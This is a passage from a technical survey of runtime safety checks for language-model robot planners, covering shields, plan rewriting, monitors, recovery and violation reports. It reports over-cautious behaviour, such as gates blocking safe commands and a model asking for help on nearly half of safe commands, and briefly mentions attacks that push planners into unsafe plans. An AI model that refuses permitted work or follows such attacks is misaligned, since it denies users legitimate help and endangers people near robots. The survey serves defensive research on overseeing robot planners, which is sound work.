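The robot may be moving when a check fails, so the check has to trigger a stop well before the robot reaches the limit. Dwedar and colleagues allow about 1.2 seconds for a complete decision, from receiving the data to sending the command. In that time, the robot travels about 11 cm at its average speed of 0.09 m/s, or 1.2 m at its peak speed of 1.0 m/s. Braking from speed $v$ at $b$ m/s² adds $v^2/2b$ metres, which is half a metre at peak speed if $b = 1$. Dwedar and colleagues enlarge the obstacles partly to allow for the decision delay, and they leave emergency braking to the robots' own controllers.

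**Stopping immediately can be dangerous if the robot is carrying or pouring something.** In one of the test tasks from Zhu and colleagues, a person reaches towards a mug while the robot is pouring hot water into it. If the arm freezes, the kettle stays tilted and the water keeps flowing, so the robot has to tip the kettle back before it stops. It is also dangerous for an arm to stop while holding a knife above someone's hand.

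**The robot may still have an obligation to meet.** If a rule requires it to close the fridge after opening it, halting before it does so breaks the rule.

A *safe stopping state* is a state in which the robot can remain indefinitely without breaking any constraint. For rules in temporal logic, one can test this by supposing that the present moment repeats forever. If $\sigma_0, \ldots, \sigma_i$ is the run so far and $\varphi$ combines all the constraints, the robot may stop at $i$ if

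$$\sigma_0\,\sigma_1 \ldots \sigma_{i-1}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_i \ldots \models \varphi.$$

The kitchen passes this test at the start of the bathroom task, because a robot that stays there forever never enters a room too early. The open fridge fails because nobody closes it in the repeated run.

The formula covers only what its propositions describe. The robot must also be physically able to stay at rest where it is, with its load supported, even if the power fails. The definition of safe also depends on what the designer assumes other people will do. For example, a robot parked in a hospital corridor may be safe only until someone needs to push a bed through.

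This suggests a stricter test, which approves an action only if the robot can reach a safe stopping state from every point along the way. The robot with the low battery passes only while it has enough charge to get back. Passing the test confirms, before the action starts, that an escape exists. For the kettle, the escape is to tip it upright and put it down, and a check that can only stop the robot cannot trigger that.

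### Substituting an action

A shield can order it, because a shield chooses an action itself when the planner's choice is inadmissible. Formally, a shield is a state machine $(Q, q_0, \lambda, \delta)$. $Q$ is its set of internal states, and $q_0$ is the one it starts in. At each step, the shield is in some state $q$, observes the world state $s$ and receives the planner's action $a$. Its output function selects the action that the robot will carry out,

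$$a' = \lambda(q, s, a),$$

and its transition function then updates its memory, $q' = \delta(q, s, a')$. A good shield meets two requirements. The action $a'$ must be admissible and must leave at least one admissible action for the next step, whatever the surroundings do within the designer's assumptions. And if the planner's action already satisfies this, the shield must pass it unchanged, so $a' = a$.

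Suppose a shield guards the bathroom robot, and the planner proposes "walk to bathroom" from the kitchen. The shield could replace this with "walk to bedroom". If the planner kept proposing the bathroom, the shield could replace the second proposal with "walk to living room" and allow the third. The planner would reach its goal without learning either rule. But the shield could also substitute "stay in the kitchen" every time. That would meet both requirements, yet the robot would never reach the bathroom, because the definition covers only safety, not the goal.

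The planner also needs to be told about the substitution. If its state places the robot in the bathroom, its next action might be "turn on the tap" while the robot is in the bedroom. The shield updates its own state using $a'$, the action the robot actually performed, and the planner has to do the same.

A smaller substitution keeps the action and changes only how the robot performs it. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), the check can allow a request, modify it, deny it or send it to a person. If the request is to grasp something in a space the robot shares with people, the check can lower the force and speed. The planner can usually keep the rest of its plan, but it may need to allow more time because a slower grasp could make the robot miss a later deadline.

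### Rewriting the plan

Replacing actions one at a time can keep the robot safe but stop it from doing anything useful. RoboGuard, a system by Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, works on the whole plan. A language model first turns general safety rules into temporal-logic formulas for the particular scene. This model is separate from the planner, so malicious instructions to the planner don't reach it. If the proposed plan conflicts with the formulas, a synthesis program builds a plan that satisfies them and stays as close as possible to what the user asked for.

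In general terms, if $\pi$ is the proposed plan and $\varphi$ the safety formula, the program looks for

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi' \models \varphi} d(\pi, \pi'),$$

where $d$ measures how far two plans differ. A lot depends on $d$. Take the one-step plan "walk to bathroom". The useful correction adds two steps, the bedroom and the living room. Deleting the only step also gives an admissible plan, and it takes just one change. A measure that simply counted changes would therefore keep the robot in the kitchen. The measure has to treat missing the goal as a much larger departure than taking a detour.

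Rewriting the plan leaves the planner with less work than any other response that still finishes the task. The synthesis program does the replanning, so it needs a good model of the available actions and their effects, and it can succeed only if an admissible plan exists.

Qin and colleagues report that when RoboGuard's developers tested it against attacks designed to make the planner misbehave, it reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. It did much worse in SafeGate's benchmark, where it authorised 39 of 100 unsafe commands and blocked 21 of 83 safe ones. SafeGate's developers were comparing RoboGuard with their own system, on commands they had collected, and they scored only whether it let a command through, not the quality of any plan it rewrote. In a separate simulation test, RoboGuard authorised 28 of 30 hazardous tasks. SafeGate's developers attribute this to its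 prewritten rules, which didn't cover dangers that came from missing information or from what would happen after the task. The explanation is plausible, because a program can only rewrite a plan to satisfy rules that it has.

### Asking a person

Sometimes finding a safe plan requires more information, which SafeGate requests before it starts planning. If an important fact is missing, such as what is in a bottle or who will receive it, SafeGate asks the user and then repeats its analysis with the answer. If it has identified a hazard for which it has no rule, a person must first add a description of the hazard and the conditions that would prevent it, which gives the planner a new constraint.

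Deciding when to ask for help is hard. SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe commands in its benchmark and none of the unsafe ones, but it asked for help on only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, for which asking was the right response. GPT-4o, a 2024 model working from a single prompt, asked for help on 91.3% of the ambiguous commands, but also on 48.2% of the safe ones. A robot that questions nearly half of all safe commands will annoy people, and they may start to approve everything without reading it.

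An approval doesn't have to override the check. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the experimenters always told the planner to go ahead when it asked for permission. This reply added no facts and didn't change any check's decision, so the check could still refuse the same movement. Qin and colleagues instead make approval one of the conditions for some risky actions. In their simulation, the check blocked every such request that lacked approval. They generated the approvals at random, so the simulation tests whether the check enforces the approval requirement, not whether people would make good decisions.

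### Noticing the problem and recovering from it

Qin and colleagues also compared several ways of handling failures on a simulated robot arm with a wheeled base. In their own design, a check first determines whether the robot may use the requested skill and whether the force, speed and location are acceptable. A monitor then tracks the robot during the action. If something goes wrong, a recovery component can retry, return the robot to an earlier safe state, end the action so that the planner can replan, or call a person.

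Each method went through 1,000 randomised trials. In half of them, the planner tried something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone or using a skill without permission. In the other half, the robot began an authorised action and the simulator then introduced a problem, such as too much force or a person coming close. A separate experiment introduced failures the robot could recover from, including failed grasps and blocked paths.

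The comparison included a robot with no checks, one that applied fixed rules before acting, and one whose skills each contained their own safety checks. Two more methods imitated published systems. One followed AutoRT, in which a language model screens proposed tasks against a written "constitution". The other was named after RoboGuard but only checked each request a second time, with tighter force and speed limits. RoboGuard's main response is to generate a safer plan, which this method never did, so its results provide little evidence about how well that response works.

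| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during execution | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before acting | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
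| Qin and colleagues | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

Interception is the share of unauthorised actions that the method blocked before they started. Detection is the share of later violations that it identified. Unsafe continuation is how often the robot carried on despite a violation, and recovery is the share of recoverable failures that the robot overcame.

The full design did no better than the AutoRT and RoboGuard imitations at stopping unauthorised actions. Its advantage was in handling violations after an action had started. Part of that advantage was guaranteed by how the comparison was set up, because a method without a monitor can't detect a violation during execution and so continues unsafely every time.

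The simulation's settings also largely determine the detection rate. The monitor had a fixed probability of detecting a violation in each of the four environments, set at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively. These average 0.6, close to the reported 61.3%. The study therefore shows what a monitor of a given quality would achieve within this design, and a real robot's sensors might do better or worse.

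The rate of unsafe continuation was lower than the monitor's 38.7% miss rate, perhaps because the monitor has more than one chance to detect a violation that lasts. If it detects the violation with probability $p$ at each observation, and the observations are independent, it detects it within $k$ observations with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.3$ and three observations, that is about 66%. But the robot is still in violation during the second and third observations, and a person standing next to it may be hurt before the monitor detects the violation. The monitor also missed people coming too close more often than any other violation. It detected only 24.8% of these cases because it monitored for people in just one of the four environments, the one designated as shared with humans.

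The recovery figures are better evidence that the response itself matters. When Qin and colleagues removed the recovery component and kept the monitor, detection barely changed, but successful recovery fell from 93.0% to 31.1%, about as low as with no checks at all. Even the full design returned the robot to an earlier state in only 53.3% of attempts. Some skills have nothing to reverse, and the simulation made about one in ten attempts to reverse the others fail. On a physical robot, a failed return can leave the arm stuck in a position where it isn't safe to stop.

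## What does a useful reason for rejection contain?

After most of these responses, the planner still has to find another way to do the task, and it must work from a violation report. Wu and colleagues distinguish reports of what failed, which name the broken rule, from reports of why it failed, which trace the violation to facts about the scene. In practice, there are more than two levels.

### Six levels of detail

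Suppose the robot is in the kitchen and the planner submits the plan "walk to bathroom, walk to toilet". Each row of the table adds one piece of information to the rows above it.

| Level | What the message adds |
|---|---|
| Rejection | The check rejects the plan. |
| Constraint | The plan breaks the rule "enter the living room before the bathroom". |
| Step and state change | Step 1, "walk to bathroom", would change "the robot is in the bathroom" from false to true. |
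| Violating trace | At the start, the robot is in the kitchen and has visited no other room. After step 1, it is in the bathroom and still has not visited the living room. |
| Causal chain | The rule keeps the robot out of the bathroom until it has entered the living room. It has not entered the living room, and step 1 puts it in the bathroom, so step 1 breaks the rule. |
| Suggested repair | Walk to the bedroom, then the living room, then the bathroom. |

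Naming the constraint rules out the worst misunderstanding, that the bathroom is off limits. Naming the step matters more in longer plans. If a plan fails at step 14, the first 13 steps violated no constraints, and the planner may be able to keep them.

Sometimes the planner needs to change an earlier step than the one that breaks the rule. When the safety chip blocks the robot from stopping because it hasn't visited the statue, the robot has to visit the statue only because it crossed the hallway earlier. The trace includes that crossing along with everything else the robot did, and the causal chain identifies it as the step that created the obligation.

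In the bathroom example, the causal chain adds little because the plan and the rule use the same words. It adds more when the rule is general. A planner that brings a fork close to a live toaster may not connect this with a rule about conductive objects near electrical appliances unless the report states that the fork is metal.

A complete record for the bathroom plan could look like this:

| Field | Value |
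|---|---|
| Plan | Attempt 1: walk to bathroom, walk to toilet |
| Verdict | Violation |
| Constraint | C1: enter the living room before the bathroom, $(\neg\,\text{bathroom})\;W\;\text{living room}$ |
| Step | 1, "walk to bathroom" |
| State change | "In the bathroom" goes from false to true |
| Trace | Kitchen → bathroom |
| Facts | Living room not visited (source: log of rooms entered); robot in the bathroom after step 1 (source: prediction) |
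| Related constraint | C2: enter the bedroom before the living room |
| Suggested repair | Bedroom, living room, bathroom, toilet (passed the same check) |

The *plan* field shows which attempt the report is about. The *verdict* field distinguishes between a violation, an unmet obligation, and "unknown". The planner can fix an unmet obligation by adding actions. An "unknown" verdict calls for more information, so the report should name the missing fact instead of a broken constraint. The gate in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* gives similar feedback on whole commands. It returns its decision with the rule that triggered it and the hazards or unknowns responsible, and it can add a question for the user.

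The *constraint* field includes the formula because the check enforces the formula and the English wording may be ambiguous. The *step*, *state change* and *trace* fields locate the violation. The *facts* field lists a source for each fact because a log entry, a prediction and an assumption can be wrong in different ways.

The *related constraint* is a rule that the plan hasn't broken but that any repair going through the living room must satisfy. The first error message in Yang and colleagues' run left this rule out. The note beside the *suggested repair* records that a person or program has tested it.

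### Counterexamples

The trace in this record is a *counterexample*, which is a run that the world model permits and that breaks the constraint. The world model describes which actions are possible and what can happen after each one. If $\operatorname{Runs}(M, \pi)$ contains every run that the model $M$ permits when the robot follows the plan $\pi$, then a counterexample to the constraint $\varphi$ is a run

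$$\sigma \in \operatorname{Runs}(M, \pi) \quad\text{with}\quad \sigma \not\models \varphi.$$

If the model gives every action exactly one outcome, the plan has only one run, and the check can find any violation by simulating that run. The part of the run up to the violation is the plan's *violating prefix*. Going from the kitchen to the bathroom is one example.

If the surroundings can change on their own, the same plan has many possible runs. Suppose a robot has to carry a kettle of hot water past a doorway without coming within a metre of anyone, and the only person nearby is in the next room. A simulation that keeps her there finds no violation. But if the model allows her to walk through the doorway at any time, a search over everything she might do finds a run in which she steps out just as the robot passes. This counterexample shows which event to guard against, so the planner can wait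 until she has gone by or choose another route.

A safety check can also search over plans instead of surroundings. One definition in the SafeGate paper covers whether a particular plan passes through a hazardous situation, and another covers whether any plausible plan for the command would. If any plausible plan would pass through one, that is a reason to be careful with the command, but it isn't a counterexample to the proposed plan, which may avoid the hazard.

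Many runtime checks return only something like a counterexample, because a full search takes a lot of computation. If the surroundings can change in three ways at each of ten steps, a full search must cover $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ runs. It also needs a model of how people and objects behave, which many checks don't have. If the model allows too many behaviors, every plan has a counterexample, since a person could step in front of the robot anywhere. It is much easier to simulate one expected run, or watch the real one, and report the prefix that ends in a violation.

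Some violations can't be shown in any finite trace. While the fridge is open, for example, the check can report only the run so far and the obligation that remains.

A single failing run also wouldn't explain why the robot, having picked up a dirty cup, may not pick up the bleach. If it did, every continuation the planner could propose would break one of the two kitchen rules, so the report has to name both rules.

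### Counterexample-guided synthesis

The idea of returning a counterexample to help another program improve comes from automatic programming. In *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, a synthesiser proposes a program and a verifier checks it against a formal specification. If the program fails, the verifier returns an input that causes the failure. The synthesiser then repairs or discards the program, and the loop continues until the verifier finds no failures. One counterexample can eliminate many candidates, because it rules out every program that makes the same mistake on that input.

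In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) use a language model as the synthesiser to write a *heuristic*, a function $h$ that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A planner can then use hill climbing, which always moves to a state with a lower $h$ and gets stuck if there isn't one. Pereira and colleagues therefore require that every non-goal state the planner can reach this way has a move that lowers $h$, and that no such move leads to a dead end.

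One of their examples shows how a heuristic can fail. A robot arm moves blocks between stacks. Block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. An early version of the function counts two points for each misplaced block, so $h = 4$. Lifting block 3 subtracts a point because the arm is now holding a block, but adds two because block 1 is in the way of its destination:

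$$h = 4 - 1 + 2 = 5.$$

Lifting block 1 has the same effect, so both possible moves appear to lead away from the goal and the planner is stuck. The final version counts the blockage before the arm has lifted anything. The starting state then scores 6, and either move lowers the score to 5.

To find such failures, a program searches from the start of each training task and stops at the first state where no move improves the score. It returns that state, its score, and the score of every state one move away. The language model also receives the definition of the required property and all its earlier attempts with their failures. A percentage of solved tasks would show that the function was failing, but not that it was counting the blockage too late.

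The loop needed 3.4 candidates per run on average, whereas an earlier method generated 25 and kept the best. When Pereira and colleagues replaced the counterexamples with information about unsolved tasks and search effort, hill climbing solved about 412 of 900 test tasks instead of 623. But that version also asked the model for a function that solved more tasks under a different search method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the counterexamples.

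A robot's planner has an easier task in one respect, because its new plan has to work only once, while the heuristic has to work on tasks the language model has never seen. For both, passing means only that the check found no counterexample in the part it searched. Pereira and colleagues limited the check to 30 seconds per training task and accepted the heuristic on any task where time ran out.

### A reason taken from a proof

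The Verifiable Iterative Refinement Framework (VIRF), by Wu and colleagues, has a check that returns one of three results. If the plan is safe, the system approves it. If the check lacks a fact, it asks the user and adds the answer to its knowledge. If the plan is unsafe, the planner receives a diagnostic report and either submits a new plan or refuses the task. The system rejects the task if it still has no safe plan after a fixed number of rounds.

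In one worked example, the planner wants to heat a pot in a microwave. The plan has seven steps: find the microwave, pick up the pot, find the microwave again, open it, put the pot in, close it and switch it on. The check simulates these steps in order and runs a reasoning program on the scene after each one. The relevant rule defines unsafe microwave usage as

$$\text{Microwave} \;\sqcap\; \exists\,\text{hasState}.\text{On} \;\sqcap\; \exists\,\text{contains}.(\text{Object} \sqcap \exists\,\text{hasMaterial}.\text{Metal}).$$

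The symbol $\sqcap$ means "and", and $\exists$ means that at least one such thing exists, so the definition covers any microwave that is on and contains a metal object. The first six steps don't meet all of its conditions. After step 7, the microwave is on and the metal pot is inside it, so the reasoner classifies the microwave as a case of unsafe usage.

The report names step 7, the rule and the smallest set of facts that produces the violation. If any of the three facts were false, this violation would not follow, so each one is a possible place to make a repair. The planner could avoid switching on the microwave, but then the food would stay cold. It is better to change the container. In a similar example with soup, the planner pours the soup from the pot into a glass bowl and heats that. (The new plan, as printed, leaves out opening the microwave, so it would still fail a check of preconditions.)

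Wu and colleagues use a template to turn the raw record into English for the planner, because they consider language models unreliable at reasoning over structured data. The template has slots for the failed step, the rule and its danger level, the causal explanation, the objects involved and a suggested correction. The message ends with an instruction to produce a new plan, or to abort if no safe plan is possible.

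A valid proof can reach a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. In the microwave example, the scene description doesn't give the pot's material, so the reasoner infers that it is metal from a general statement that all pots are metal. If this pot were ceramic, the report would give a valid proof of a danger that didn't exist. Marking the material as an assumption would let the planner look at the pot, or ask about it, before going to find a bowl.

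It would also help to separate the facts that the plan brings about from those that were already true. In another of Wu and colleagues' scenarios, the robot is told to scrub a filthy sink with the available cleaners, ammonia and bleach. VIRF refuses because mixing them is dangerous. But the rule, as written, applies whenever one product is near the other, which may be true before the robot does anything. If the report included this, the planner could move one bottle away and clean with the other.

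### When a language model writes the reason

In the safety chip, the automaton detects the violation and a language model generates the explanation. Yang and colleagues give the model all the constraints in English, the actions so far, the blocked action, and the truth value of each proposition before and after every action. They ask it to explain concisely why the blocked action violates the constraints.

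For the bathroom, this query contains both rules and the action "walk to bathroom". In the state change, only "the robot is in the bathroom" goes from false to true. The joined automaton doesn't show which rule was broken, so the language model has to work that out, although the design was meant to avoid relying on it for such judgements.

An explanation is *faithful* if it names the constraint that the check found broken and the facts the verdict depends on. A fluent explanation can still be unfaithful. After the automaton blocks the walk to the bathroom, a language model might write, "The robot must not enter the bathroom during this task." The verdict is correct, but the reason is wrong. A planner that relied on this explanation would abandon a task it could complete with a detour through two rooms.

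A real explanation can also be incomplete. In the bookshelf run, when the safety check first rejected the plan to stop, the reason it gave didn't mention the statue. The robot had crossed the hallway before it picked up the book, so it almost certainly had to visit the statue already. A complete reason could have prevented the second rejection.

The problem gets worse if the English rule and the formula disagree, because the automaton enforces the formula while the language model is given only the English. One example in Yang and colleagues' translation prompt mistranslates the rule "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" as a formula that forbids picking up A until the robot has been to B.

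Suppose A is a towel and B is the bathroom. The planner proposes to pick up the towel first, and the automaton blocks it. The language model then has to explain the rejection, but the English rule requires the robot to pick up the towel first, so the model cannot give a correct reason from that rule alone. The expert who checks the translation should catch the reversal.

A program could prevent some of these errors by running a separate automaton for each rule and giving the language model only the broken rule to put into words. At the end of a plan, this would also produce the full list of unmet obligations, including the one involving the statue. Separate automata wouldn't explain the refusal to pick up the bleach, because the robot could still satisfy either of the two rules on its own.

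A program could also test the finished explanation. When the program checks the named rule alone, the trace should violate it, and changing the cited facts should change that result. The false claim that the bathroom is off limits would fail this test because the constraint set contains no such rule.

### Long reports, partial reports and bad advice

A report can contain everything relevant and still be hard to use. In one of the safety chip's queries, a robot breaks a rule by picking up a book before turning on the coffee machine. The query lists the truth values of 12 propositions at 12 moments, 144 values in all. The explanation needs only two of the propositions, whether the robot has the book and whether the coffee machine is on. In this case the language model left out the unneeded detail and sent the planner a two-sentence message.

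Pereira and colleagues send the language model much more. One counterexample with 22 blocks contains 36 facts and 13 possible moves, each of which raises the score from 38 to 39. Someone writing a general program may need all of this because the fault could be anywhere. A planner repairing a single plan usually needs less. The report it receives should include every fact needed to derive the violation and any constraint that the obvious repair is likely to break.

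A precise reason for rejection is also of little use if the planner can't connect its terms with the task. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, gave language models feedback on the syntax of their plans, failed preconditions, and whether the actions seemed to be leading to the right goal. On ordinary block-stacking problems, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 35.5% to 69.5%. When the problems used arbitrary symbols instead of meaningful names, it rose only from zero to 3.8%. The renamed problems were harder to begin with, so the wording of the feedback may not fully explain the difference.

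If a plan breaks several rules, the report may name only one. The plan "walk to bathroom, walk to living room" breaks C1 at step 1 and C2 at step 2. A check that stops at the first violation reports only C1, and the planner may need another round to discover C2. VIRF checks all the steps in parallel, so it could find both violations, but its record holds only one step and one rule.

Listing every violation has a drawback too, because the later ones depend on the earlier steps still happening. If the planner replaces step 1 with "walk to bedroom", step 2 no longer breaks C2, but the planner might still try to fix it. A full list should therefore give the violations in order and mark the later ones as provisional.

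Suggested repairs need particular care. The obvious suggestion for C1 is to enter the living room first, but this breaks C2. VIRF's template has a slot for a suggestion, but the record used to fill the template has no field for one. The proof can't directly supply a suggestion either, because it shows why one plan fails without producing another that works.

The check can test a suggestion against the whole constraint set before sending it. For the bathroom, it could search the automaton for the shortest permitted route and return the bedroom, then the living room, then the bathroom. The check would then be doing most of the planning itself, much as RoboGuard does when it rewrites a plan, and would need an equally good model of the goal and the available actions. Without such a model, it is safer to leave the suggestion out.

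### When no plan can satisfy the rules

Suppose a third rule, C3, forbids the robot from entering the bedroom. The planner proposes the bathroom, then the living room, then the bedroom, and the reports name C1, C2 and C3 in turn. All three reports are accurate, but none shows that the task is impossible.

To show this, the report needs a *minimal conflicting set*. This is a set of constraints that no plan can satisfy together while still reaching the goal, but that would become satisfiable if any one of them were absent. If $\operatorname{Plans}(g, K)$ contains every plan that reaches the goal $g$ and obeys all the constraints in $K$, then $K$ is a minimal conflicting set if

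$$\operatorname{Plans}(g, K) = \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{Plans}(g, K \setminus \{c\}) \neq \varnothing \;\text{ for every } c \in K.$$

The set $\{C1, C2, C3\}$ meets both conditions. Without C1, the robot could go straight to the bathroom. Without C2, it could go through the living room. Without C3, it could take the original route through all three rooms. A rule about closing the fridge wouldn't belong in the set, because the task would still be impossible without it.

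The minimal cores that Lignos and colleagues computed for users follow the same idea, but they could include parts of the task itself. VIRF's smallest set of facts explains why one plan failed, whereas a minimal conflicting set explains why every plan must fail.

A simple way to find a minimal conflicting set is to start with all the constraints and remove them one at a time, putting a constraint back if its removal makes a plan possible and leaving it out otherwise. The constraints that remain after one pass form a minimal conflicting set, although there may be others.

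With ten constraints, this takes ten searches. A search that finds no plan must prove that none exists, which is much harder than testing a single plan. If a search runs out of time, the program can't conclude that the rules conflict, because a longer search might have found a plan.

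## How does the planner replan, and when does the loop end?

The planner can receive a violation report as text in a prompt, as a new fact in a planning problem, or as a request to rewrite only the part of the plan that failed. The choice affects how long the robot waits and how easily the planner can repeat its mistake.

### Adding the report to the prompt

A language model can read the report directly. In EvoPlan, Nukapotula and colleagues put VAL's feedback on a failed plan into the next prompt. On 300 ordinary block-stacking problems, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B solved 86.7% with a single attempt and 99.7% with up to ten, using about 1.5 times as many tokens. The gain could come from the feedback or just from the extra attempts.

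EvoPlan keeps a collection of candidate plans and chooses one to edit in each round. This isn't clearly better than repairing a single plan repeatedly. On 100 problems with misleading action names, a loop that repaired one plan solved 88, while two runs with a collection solved 82 and 74. The collection did produce shorter plans, which averaged 1.25 actions more than the shortest possible, compared with 2.24 for the single-plan loop. If a robot has to wait for its plan, finding a valid one probably matters more than saving an action.

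Nothing forces a language model to act on what its prompt contains, so a mistake can come back after a correct report.

### Adding a fact to the planning problem

Every plan a classical planner returns is consistent with the facts in its planning problem, but the planner can't interpret English. EvoPlan's execution loop therefore turns movement failures into *failure facts*. For example, `route-blocked(route2)` means that the navigation software found no path along that route, or that the robot came too close to someone on it. Another fact, `no-safe-approach(robot1, human1)`, means that every available route passes too close to a particular person.

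Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel to an office that it can reach by two corridors, and a person is standing in the second. The action "drive along route 2" has the precondition that route 2 is not blocked. If $I$ describes the robot's current situation, the system replaces it with

$$I' = I \cup \{\text{route-blocked}(\text{route2})\}$$

and plans again from where the robot is now. Every plan that uses route 2 is now invalid, however it arranges the other steps. EvoPlan's planner is a language model, so it could still propose route 2, but VAL would reject the plan before the robot moved.

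A planning problem can also include rules about order. After a report about the living-room rule, a program could add "has visited the living room" to the preconditions for entering the bathroom. That change should last for the whole task, whereas a blocked route may be clear again in a minute. If the planning problem still lists the route as blocked after it clears, the planner will keep avoiding an empty corridor and may abandon a task that has become possible. Nukapotula and colleagues marked people with discs on their physical robot's navigation map, and the software automatically removed 25 of the 28 discs after losing track of the person.

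Replanning with a language model can be slow. In one simulated mission, the robot had to find and inspect objects that nobody had listed in advance. Each recovery required a language model call that lasted 50 to 80 seconds. The robot completed three of five trials. In the other two, the plans were valid, but the navigation software abandoned some of the destinations. In separate simulated runs with people in the way, the classical planner Fast Downward typically found a new plan in about a tenth of a second. On the physical robot, which used a commercial model over a network, getting an accepted plan took a median of 18 seconds. Meanwhile, a faster layer steered the robot around people within about 0.2 seconds without changing the plan.

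Fast Downward, a classical planner, needs the goal and the actions to use the same vocabulary. If the goal is a "heated" potato and no action mentions "heated", it finds no plan. Nukapotula and colleagues gave it 134 household tasks, and it solved all 59 without such a mismatch and none of the 75 with one. EvoPlan solved 98.5% of the same tasks, but it first had a language model translate the goal into the vocabulary of the actions. Fast Downward ran without that translation. A classical planner given the translated goal might have done as well, and much faster.

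A program can also make the repair itself. In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses each action, and a symbolic component tries to satisfy any of the action's preconditions that don't hold. On simulated household tasks, about 23% of the actions GPT-4o proposed were invalid, and the component repaired 70% of those. The share of completed tasks rose from 62% to 97%.

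With a four-legged robot, the same addition raised the number of completed tasks from five to seven out of ten. The robot completed five tasks that it had failed with the language model alone, but failed three that it had completed before. Each task was run roughly once, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Byrd and colleagues' full system, which also searches for a complete symbolic plan before each action, completed all ten tasks.

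### Rewriting only the part that failed

If one step of a long plan fails, most of the plan may still be good. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, keep the good parts by dividing each household task into two to five sub-goals. The language model writes a block of steps $\pi^{(k)}$ for each sub-goal, and the whole plan is the blocks joined in order:

$$\pi = \pi^{(1)} \,\Vert\, \pi^{(2)} \,\Vert \cdots \Vert\, \pi^{(K)}.$$

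In their example, the robot is supposed to pick up a potato before it has opened the fridge. The repair goes as follows:

1. A program simulates the steps the robot has completed, to work out the current state.
2. It finds the sub-goal that contains the failed step.
3. The language model receives that sub-goal, the state, the failed step and the reason, and writes a new ending for the block.
4. The check tests the new ending. If it fails, the model gets one chance to revise it.
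5. The program attaches the later blocks unchanged.

A repair therefore needs at most two calls to the model. Bui and colleagues tested this in simulation by causing one failure partway through each task. Every method they compared recovered every time, so the test does not show which is more reliable. On single-goal tasks, SAGE needed 1.18 calls per recovery, while methods that replanned the whole task needed 2.87 to 3.71. When longer tasks were included, those methods used 2.4 to 3.3 times as many calls as SAGE. The saving applies only to recovery, and over a whole task SAGE used about seven times as many tokens as a planner that wrote its plan in one go.

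A local repair can also miss a solution that lies outside the failed block. Suppose a robot must take bleach to the bathroom and a dirty cup to the kitchen, and it may not enter the kitchen after touching bleach. If the plan delivers the bleach first, it fails in the cup's block, at "walk to kitchen", and no new ending for that block can fix it. Swapping the two errands would solve the problem, but to find that solution, the planner must reconsider the whole task before the robot picks up the bleach.

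The later blocks may also depend on something the repair changed. If the old steps left the fridge open and the new ones close it, a later step that takes milk from the fridge will fail. SAGE tests only the new ending during the repair, so it relies on checking each later action when its turn comes.

### How many plans a reason can exclude

In the bathroom example, the robot starts in the kitchen, and only five plans reach the bathroom without repeating a room. C1 requires the robot to visit the living room before the bathroom, and C2 requires it to visit the bedroom before the living room.

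| Plan | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Bathroom | Breaks C1 |
| Bedroom, bathroom | Breaks C1 |
| Living room, bathroom | Breaks C2 |
| Living room, bedroom, bathroom | Breaks C2 |
| Bedroom, living room, bathroom | Admissible |

A bare rejection excludes only the rejected plan, so in the worst case the planner tries all four inadmissible plans and succeeds on its fifth attempt. A report that names C1 excludes two of those four plans at once, and one that names C2 excludes the other two. After at most two rejections, only the admissible plan is left.

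The average difference is smaller. A planner that picks at random from the plans it hasn't excluded gets two rejections on average without reasons and about 1.3 with them. Checking one action at a time also reduces the difference, because a refusal without a reason then excludes every plan that begins the same way. In that case the planner gets at most three refusals, first for moving from the kitchen to the bathroom and to the living room, and then for moving from the bedroom to the bathroom.

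In larger problems the gap grows quickly. Suppose there are five other rooms instead of two, and five rules require the robot to visit them in a fixed order on its way to the bathroom. The number of plans without repeated rooms is

$$1 + 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 326,$$

where the terms count the plans that pass through zero, one, two, three, four and five of the other rooms. Only one plan is admissible. Bare rejections of whole plans could take 325 rounds, while reports that name a rule would take at most five.

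The same argument works for any fixed constraint set $K$ with $k$ members. Let $R_i$ be the set of constraints reported after $i$ rejections, so $R_0$ is empty. Suppose the planner's next plan always obeys everything in $R_i$. If the check rejects that plan, it must have broken some constraint $c$ outside $R_i$, so the report adds a new member:

$$R_{i+1} = R_i \cup \{c\}, \qquad |R_{i+1}| = |R_i| + 1.$$

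$R_i$ has at most $k$ members, so there can be at most $k$ rejections. After that, any plan the planner produces is admissible. The planner may also find that no plan obeys all the reported constraints. In that case the task is impossible, because the unreported constraints could only exclude more plans.

The bound holds only if the reports are accurate and the planner applies each rule to every case it covers. If the planner is told that a metal pot must not go in a running microwave and learns only to avoid that pot, it may try a metal fork next, and it would then need a separate rejection for each object. The relevant facts must also stay the same. A planner that has learned to keep the robot away from people can still break that rule if someone walks into the robot's path.

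### Why a language model may need more attempts

A language model can revise its plan to satisfy the rule named in the latest report and again break a rule named in an earlier one. Suppose it proposes "living room, bathroom", and the report names C2 as the broken rule. The model adds the bedroom but drops the living room, which gives "bedroom, bathroom" and breaks C1. To fix C1, it puts the living room back and drops the bedroom, which restores the original plan. It could alternate between these two plans forever, even though every report is correct and there are only two rules.

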